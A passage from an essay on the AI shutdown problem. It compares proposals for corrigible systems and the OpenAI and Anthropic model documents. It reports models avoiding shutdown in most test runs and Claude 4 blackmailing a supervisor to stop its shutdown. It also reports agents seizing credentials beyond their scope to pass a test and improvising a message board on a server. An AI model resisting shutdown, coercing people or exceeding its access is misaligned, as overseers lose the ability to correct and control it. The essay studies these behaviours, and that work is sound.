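Thorstad objects that the method sacrifices too much usefulness. The researchers score usefulness by how well an agent does for the length of run it gets, so the score leaves out the benefit of running longer. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, an agent that chooses each half the time collects 50.5 coins on average. One that always chooses the long run collects 100, but both get a perfect usefulness score. He compares this to a man who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be richer for it whether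 or not he goes to jail, forgetting that paying affects whether he goes to jail.

This would be a serious loss for a system that has to keep itself running, such as one that cools a vault and needs to guard its own power supply. It matters much less if people decide how long the system runs. The library wants the archive system to work until evening, but the librarians can arrange that themselves, and they may well accept the inconvenience to have a system that doesn't interfere with its off switch.

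*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) instead proposes building a system whose terminal goal is to be shut down. If the system became able to escape control, it would use that ability to press its own off button, which would also warn its developers that it had the ability. The difficulty, shown in the bottom row of the earlier table, is that the system might provoke people into pressing the button. The paper argues that this danger isn't so serious, but the goal would be a bad one for a system that had learned that harming people was the quickest way to get their attention.

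### A system with no terminal goal

In 2025, some alignment researchers proposed giving AI systems no terminal goals at all. Their argument begins with someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, she doesn't care if the oven melts and the remaining eggs smash on the floor. But getting cocoa powder is only a step towards the cake, and if she wrecks the oven on her way out to buy it, she can't bake anything. An instrumental goal therefore comes with limits that a terminal goal lacks, because the agent mustn't spoil the other things it needs.

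A chef in a restaurant has more reasons to limit what she does to bake a cake. She bakes it because a customer ordered it and she wants the business to succeed. She doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so she avoids wasting ingredients or breaking tools. She puts the eggs back where the other chefs will look for them. All the chefs need clean plates, counter space and money. If the cake were her only goal, she would take as much of these as she could. Because she wants the whole business to succeed, she leaves them for the others and wipes down the counter when she has a moment.

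The proposal is to build a system whose goals are all of this second kind. It would pursue its tasks while trying not to use up or damage the means that most people need for most purposes, and it would keep its work easy for others to see and predict. This uses instrumental convergence as a safety measure, because if nearly everyone needs the same few things, a system can avoid interfering with people without knowing what each of them wants. The proposal also does more than an impact penalty, which discourages changes to the world but gives a system no reason to tell anyone what it has changed.

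In the restaurant example, the chef leaves plates for her colleagues because they all want the restaurant to succeed. As the researchers point out, she has no such reason to be considerate to a taxi driver in another city. The proposal removes the shared goal, so somebody has to train the consideration into the system directly. If that training worked, the system would leave plates for others as an end in itself, which would be hard to distinguish from having a terminal goal. That goal might still be much safer than maximising the number of cakes.

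A system that protected only the means most people need could also fail people whose aims require unusual ones. Suppose one cook keeps a sourdough starter that her grandmother began. Nobody else uses it, and it takes up counter space that everyone wants, so the system would have a reason to throw it out. In the village, a family might want one song to stay unrecorded and pass only from mother to daughter. Most people's plans require storage, money and information, but not that kind of secrecy, so a system that made information widely available could harm the family.

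The system could instead protect whatever each person needs, but it would then have to learn what that is, which is the problem assistance games address. It may be better to protect general conditions that nearly everyone needs, including the cook and the family, such as control over their own property and the right to be asked first. But these conditions are harder to detect than clean plates, and protecting them doesn't settle a dispute between two people who claim the same jar.

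The proposal is still a sketch. Its supporters say they need to work out exactly what limits come with instrumental goals and how to train a system to have such goals. Nobody can yet test whether a system built this way would let people switch it off.

### Instrumental goals as something to manage

Willem Fourie doubts that designers can eliminate troublesome instrumental goals. In *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, he treats an AI system as an artefact, whose purpose comes from its makers and users rather than its own nature. Aristotle thought that once a builder decides on a house, bricks and beams become necessary. Fourie calls this hypothetical necessity, since nothing about bricks requires a house to exist. Similarly, when developers give a system a long-term purpose where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary even though nobody asked for it.

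He adds accident as a second source. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet a debtor, who repays him. Training, user requests and computer networks can also combine in ways that no one planned. The message board that OpenAI's agents improvised on a package server may be an example, since the server had another purpose.

Fourie concludes that instrumental goals are features to manage, not bugs that developers can patch. He doesn't ask people to accept harmful behaviour, but wants developers and regulators to shape a system's purposes, surroundings and available actions, for example by limiting how far ahead it plans.

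He is right that no useful system can do without means. An archive system that never sought storage would store nothing. But the word "necessary" makes some means sound more inevitable than they are. Preserving a song requires some protection against disaster, which could come from controlling a government or from a sealed vault, and the vault was cheaper and worked better. Developers may be unable to remove the need for protection but still be able to rule out one way of meeting it. Thornley's proposal attempts this for shutdown. If it worked on capable systems, it would show that people can remove at least one convergent goal from a system that goes on pursuing others.

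### What people would want if they knew more

Any system that takes its goal from people's present opinions has a problem when those people, like the librarian, approve bad plans. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a solution called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act on the wishes that these improved versions of people largely shared, and refrain from acting where they disagreed.

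This approach tries to fix the cause of the village's problem. Nobody would have to remember to put the freedom to change songs into a formula, because well-informed villagers would mention it. The approach could also correct wishes based on mistakes. If the villagers want to burn an old manuscript because they think it is cursed, the system would try to determine what they would want if they knew it wasn't cursed.

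Nobody knows how to carry out such a calculation, and its result may depend on details such as the order in which a person learns things. A villager who first learns how other cultures lost their songs might become a strict preservationist, while one who first hears what young musicians do with old melodies might want everything to change. Both could hold stable, informed views and still disagree.

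The proposal is also hard to reconcile with corrigibility. Suppose the villagers tell the system to stop, but it has calculated that they would tell it to continue if they were wiser. If it follows the calculation, people can no longer correct a mistake in it, because the system will attribute every objection to their ignorance. It would then act with as much certainty as the system Clark describes. Yudkowsky himself came to regard coherent extrapolated volition as too complicated for the first advanced AI and more suitable as a goal for a later stage. Until people can check the calculation, it is safer for the system to stop whenever they ask, even if it calculates that their wiser selves would want it to continue.

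### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and they disagree on whether a model should have goals of its own. OpenAI comes closer to ruling them out. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to pursue only goals that follow from their instructions and the document itself. They may not adopt any other goal as an end in itself, including self-preservation, avoiding shutdown, and accumulating credentials or computing power.

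A ban on unwanted terminal goals, meaning those pursued "as ends in themselves", wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents sought credentials as a means of passing a test. They did break OpenAI's separate rules about staying within the scope that a user has agreed to.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, describes an AI system with values. Anthropic generally prefers developing good judgement in Claude to giving it a long list of rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It wants Claude to care about people and about the effects of its actions. It also asks Claude to avoid drastic action on its own initiative, and to disagree by raising concerns or declining to take part, never by deceiving people or resisting correction. Anthropic wants this restraint to hold even when Claude is confident that it is right, whereas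 the AI in the off-switch game defers only while it is uncertain.

Each approach has a weakness that the other helps to address. If a librarian carelessly orders the archive system to minimise the number of works lost, a system with no values beyond its instructions needs some rule to protect the novelists. A system that cares about people could see the problem itself, but its values might be slightly wrong, as the village's formula was, and it would bring them to every job. Anthropic addresses this by putting the acceptance of correction above most of those values. This resembles what Soares and colleagues wanted, except that Anthropic has to instil this priority through training and has no proof that it will last.

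Evidence on whether models behave this way is mixed. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes the quiz experiment by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when nobody had told them to allow it. A clear instruction to allow shutdown in the user's message cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind's researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. They had the same success when they told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which is hard to reconcile with a strong terminal goal of survival.

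Claude 4 did worse in a different test in 2025. Testers gave it fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. That was before Anthropic published its constitution, so the test didn't measure the document's effect. A proper test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained on the document and one not, on a long job that each could finish only by ignoring a request to stop.
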